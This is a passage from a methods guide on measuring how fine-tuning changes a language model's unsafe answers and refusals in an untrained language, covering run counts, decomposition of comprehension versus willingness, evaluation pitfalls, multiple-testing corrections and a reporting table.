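Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The two constants give a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 4.4 points, as in their experiment, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40. A comparison with the original model needs roughly half as many tuned models, because the original doesn't vary from run to run.

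Few small teams will train 11 models, let alone 40. Three runs are a sensible minimum because they can reveal an unstable result, but they give a poor estimate of σ. For the Greek model, the 95% interval for σ was 2.3 to 27.7 points. The team should therefore report every run, not just the average or the best one.

Some outcomes may need more training runs than others. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same Qwen3-8B training with different seeds differed by at most 2.3 points in unsafe answers, but by up to 8.0 points in refusals of harmless prompts.

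### Separating comprehension from willingness

The 10-point rise in unsafe Swahili answers could mean that the tuned model is more willing to help with harmful requests, or that it understands more of them. Suppose Swahili speakers judge that the original model understood 180 of the 300 prompts and the tuned model understood 240. Then the 18 unsafe answers before training were 10% of the understood prompts, and the 48 after training were 20%.

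If all unsafe answers come from prompts the model understood, then

Unsafe-answer rate = share understood × unsafe share among those understood

Before training this is 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, and afterwards it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. The team can split the rise by changing one factor at a time, but the result depends on which it changes first:

| Order | Due to comprehension | Due to willingness |
|---|---|---|
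| Comprehension, then willingness | (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.1 = 2 points | 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 8 points |
| Willingness, then comprehension | (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.2 = 4 points | 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 6 points |

The difference comes from the 60 additional prompts that the tuned model understands. They would produce 6 unsafe answers at the old rate of 10%, but they produce 12 at the new rate of 20%. The extra 6 answers, or 2 points, occur only because both factors changed, so the team can't attribute them to either one alone. The team should report both splits. In this example, willingness accounts for most of the rise in both.

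The refusal rate alone could be misleading. Suppose the model refused 150 of the Swahili prompts (50%) before training and 180 (60%) afterwards. Among the prompts it understood, however, the refusal rate fell from 83% to 75%.

The split has limits even with good data. The newly understood prompts may be more dangerous than the others, which would raise the unsafe share without any change in willingness. The team can check this by looking only at prompts that both versions understood. Models also sometimes give unsafe answers to requests they have misunderstood, and the team needs to count those separately. Refusals are the hardest answers to classify, because a short refusal seldom shows how much the model understood. Testing the model on a harmless prompt with similar vocabulary and grammar can help to show this.

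### How the Greek study's own metrics misled its authors

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe several results they believed until a further check overturned them. Their tests measured accuracy on text, but the same errors could affect the marketplace's product questions or its safety test.

| Apparent result | After a further check | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The tuned model was 29.8 points better on one test | The advantage disappeared | The scorer counted the last option mentioned, which penalised models that explained their answers |
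| Reasoning in Greek was 17.5 points less accurate than in English | A difference of 1.4 points, which could be chance | The English questions were easier |
| Tuned models were 3.0 points worse at common-sense questions | They were 1.7 points better | The loss appeared only when models wrote long answers, not when they answered with a letter |
| The tuned model was 0.6 points better at maths than the original | It was 1.1 points worse | Most of the test was a machine translation that suited the tuned model |

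Most tests limit the length of an answer, which can cut answers off before they are finished. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, the original Qwen model failed to finish 670 of 1,000 Greek answers and scored 20.8%. With 4,096 tokens it scored 77.2%. The tuned model wrote much less, so the lower limit would have made training look hugely beneficial. The same limit also cuts answers off sooner in some languages than in others, since a Greek word took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens as an English one. The team should measure this ratio for Swahili.

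Cut-off answers also affect safety scores. Nikkumbh and colleagues first tested IBM's Granite model with a limit of 256 tokens, then regenerated the cut-off answers with a limit of 1,024. The share of flagged Korean answers fell from 19.2% to 14.4% for the original model but only from 40.3% to 38.8% for the tuned one, so the rise after tuning grew from about 21 points to 24. For Tiny Aya, the longer limit changed the average Korean rise only from 12.7 to 13.2 points, even though in one run the original model had reached the short limit four times as often as the tuned one.

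Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried to measure how often models got stuck repeating themselves, but every measure they tried mostly tracked answer length. Dividing by length did not fix this. They decided to redefine or drop any behavioural measure whose correlation with length was 0.6 or more in either direction. This removed three of their seven measures and a claim that the tuned model repeated itself 29 times less often.

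That rule is too strict for refusals and unsafe answers. Refusals are usually short, so a model's answers get longer when it stops refusing. Comparing only answers of similar length doesn't fully solve this, because each length group contains different prompts before and after training. It is better to report length alongside the safety results and have speakers of each language read some of the answers that changed most.

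**Translation quality.** The original Qwen model got 95.6% of 250 human-translated maths questions right, but 90.7% on a machine-translated set. The tuned models scored 1 to 3 points higher than the original on the machine-translated set. Their training examples came from the same family of commercial models as the translations, so they had probably become used to that family's style of Greek. Testing on the human-translated questions exposed the problem. A marketplace team that uses one AI model to write both its training data and its test prompts could give its model a similar advantage.

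**Scoring and overlap with the training data.** The Greek scorer misread numbers written in the local style. It read 17.500, which means 17,500 in Greek, as 17.5, and marked five correct answers wrong. This had a tiny effect on the scores, but a similar fault could matter more to a shop that asks its model about prices. In the logic test, 175 of 450 questions shared long runs of text with the training data, and removing them changed the models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points. The marketplace team should keep its test products, including other photos of the same items, out of the training set.

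In a later experiment, a default setting switched off the models' reasoning without warning. The researchers noticed only because they had rerun a known model on the same day. That model omitted the requested answer line 1.1% of the time, compared with 24% before.

### Testing many languages at once

A team that tests ten languages on four outcomes makes 40 comparisons. Even if nothing has changed, about two of them will appear significant at the 5% level. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%.

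Holm's method corrects for this. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The Swahili p-value of 0.000003 is well below the first threshold of 0.00125. A p-value of 0.03 would count as significant on its own but is above that threshold.

The correction makes real changes harder to detect, so it helps to choose a few main comparisons in advance. For the marketplace, these might be the change in unsafe Swahili answers and that change relative to English, both with a product photo. Nikkumbh and colleagues registered three main predictions and labelled nearly everything else exploratory, without correcting for the number of checks. That is reasonable as long as readers treat surprising exploratory results as needing another test.

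A threshold set in advance also prevents a team from overstating a result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model further to follow instructions about which language to reason in. They decided beforehand that compliance with requests for English reasoning had to rise by at least 15 points to count as success. It rose by 9.1 points, so they did not claim success.

Comparing several tuned models requires more statistical tests. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) proposes analysing all the models together, treating the shared questions as a source of variation, and correcting the comparisons between models for the number of tests. The marketplace team would need this if, for example, it tried several ways of mixing refusals into its training data.

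### What to report

The team should publish one table like this for each kind of input, along with the model version, precision, temperature, reasoning setting, answer limit and judge. The figures continue the invented example, and arrows point from the value before training to the value after.

| Result | English (trained) | Swahili (untrained) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, of 300 | 21 → 24 | 18 → 48 |
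| Turned unsafe / turned safe | 12 / 9 | 36 / 6 |
| Change in points (95% interval) | +1.0 (−2.0 to 4.0) | +10.0 (5.9 to 14.1) |
| McNemar p-value | 0.66 | 0.000003 |
| Change relative to English (95% interval) | | +9.0 (5.3 to 12.7) |
| Change in each training run | +1.0, −0.3, +1.7 | +10.0, +7.3, +12.0 |
| Harmful prompts understood | 300 → 300 | 180 → 240 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 264 → 258 | 150 → 180 |
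| Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | 20 → 15 | 15 → 12 |
| Answers in the language of the question, of 300 | 300 → 300 | 285 → 240 |
| Average answer length in words | 95 → 40 | 80 → 45 |
| Answers cut off | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Change in points according to human readers | +0.7 | +8.0 |
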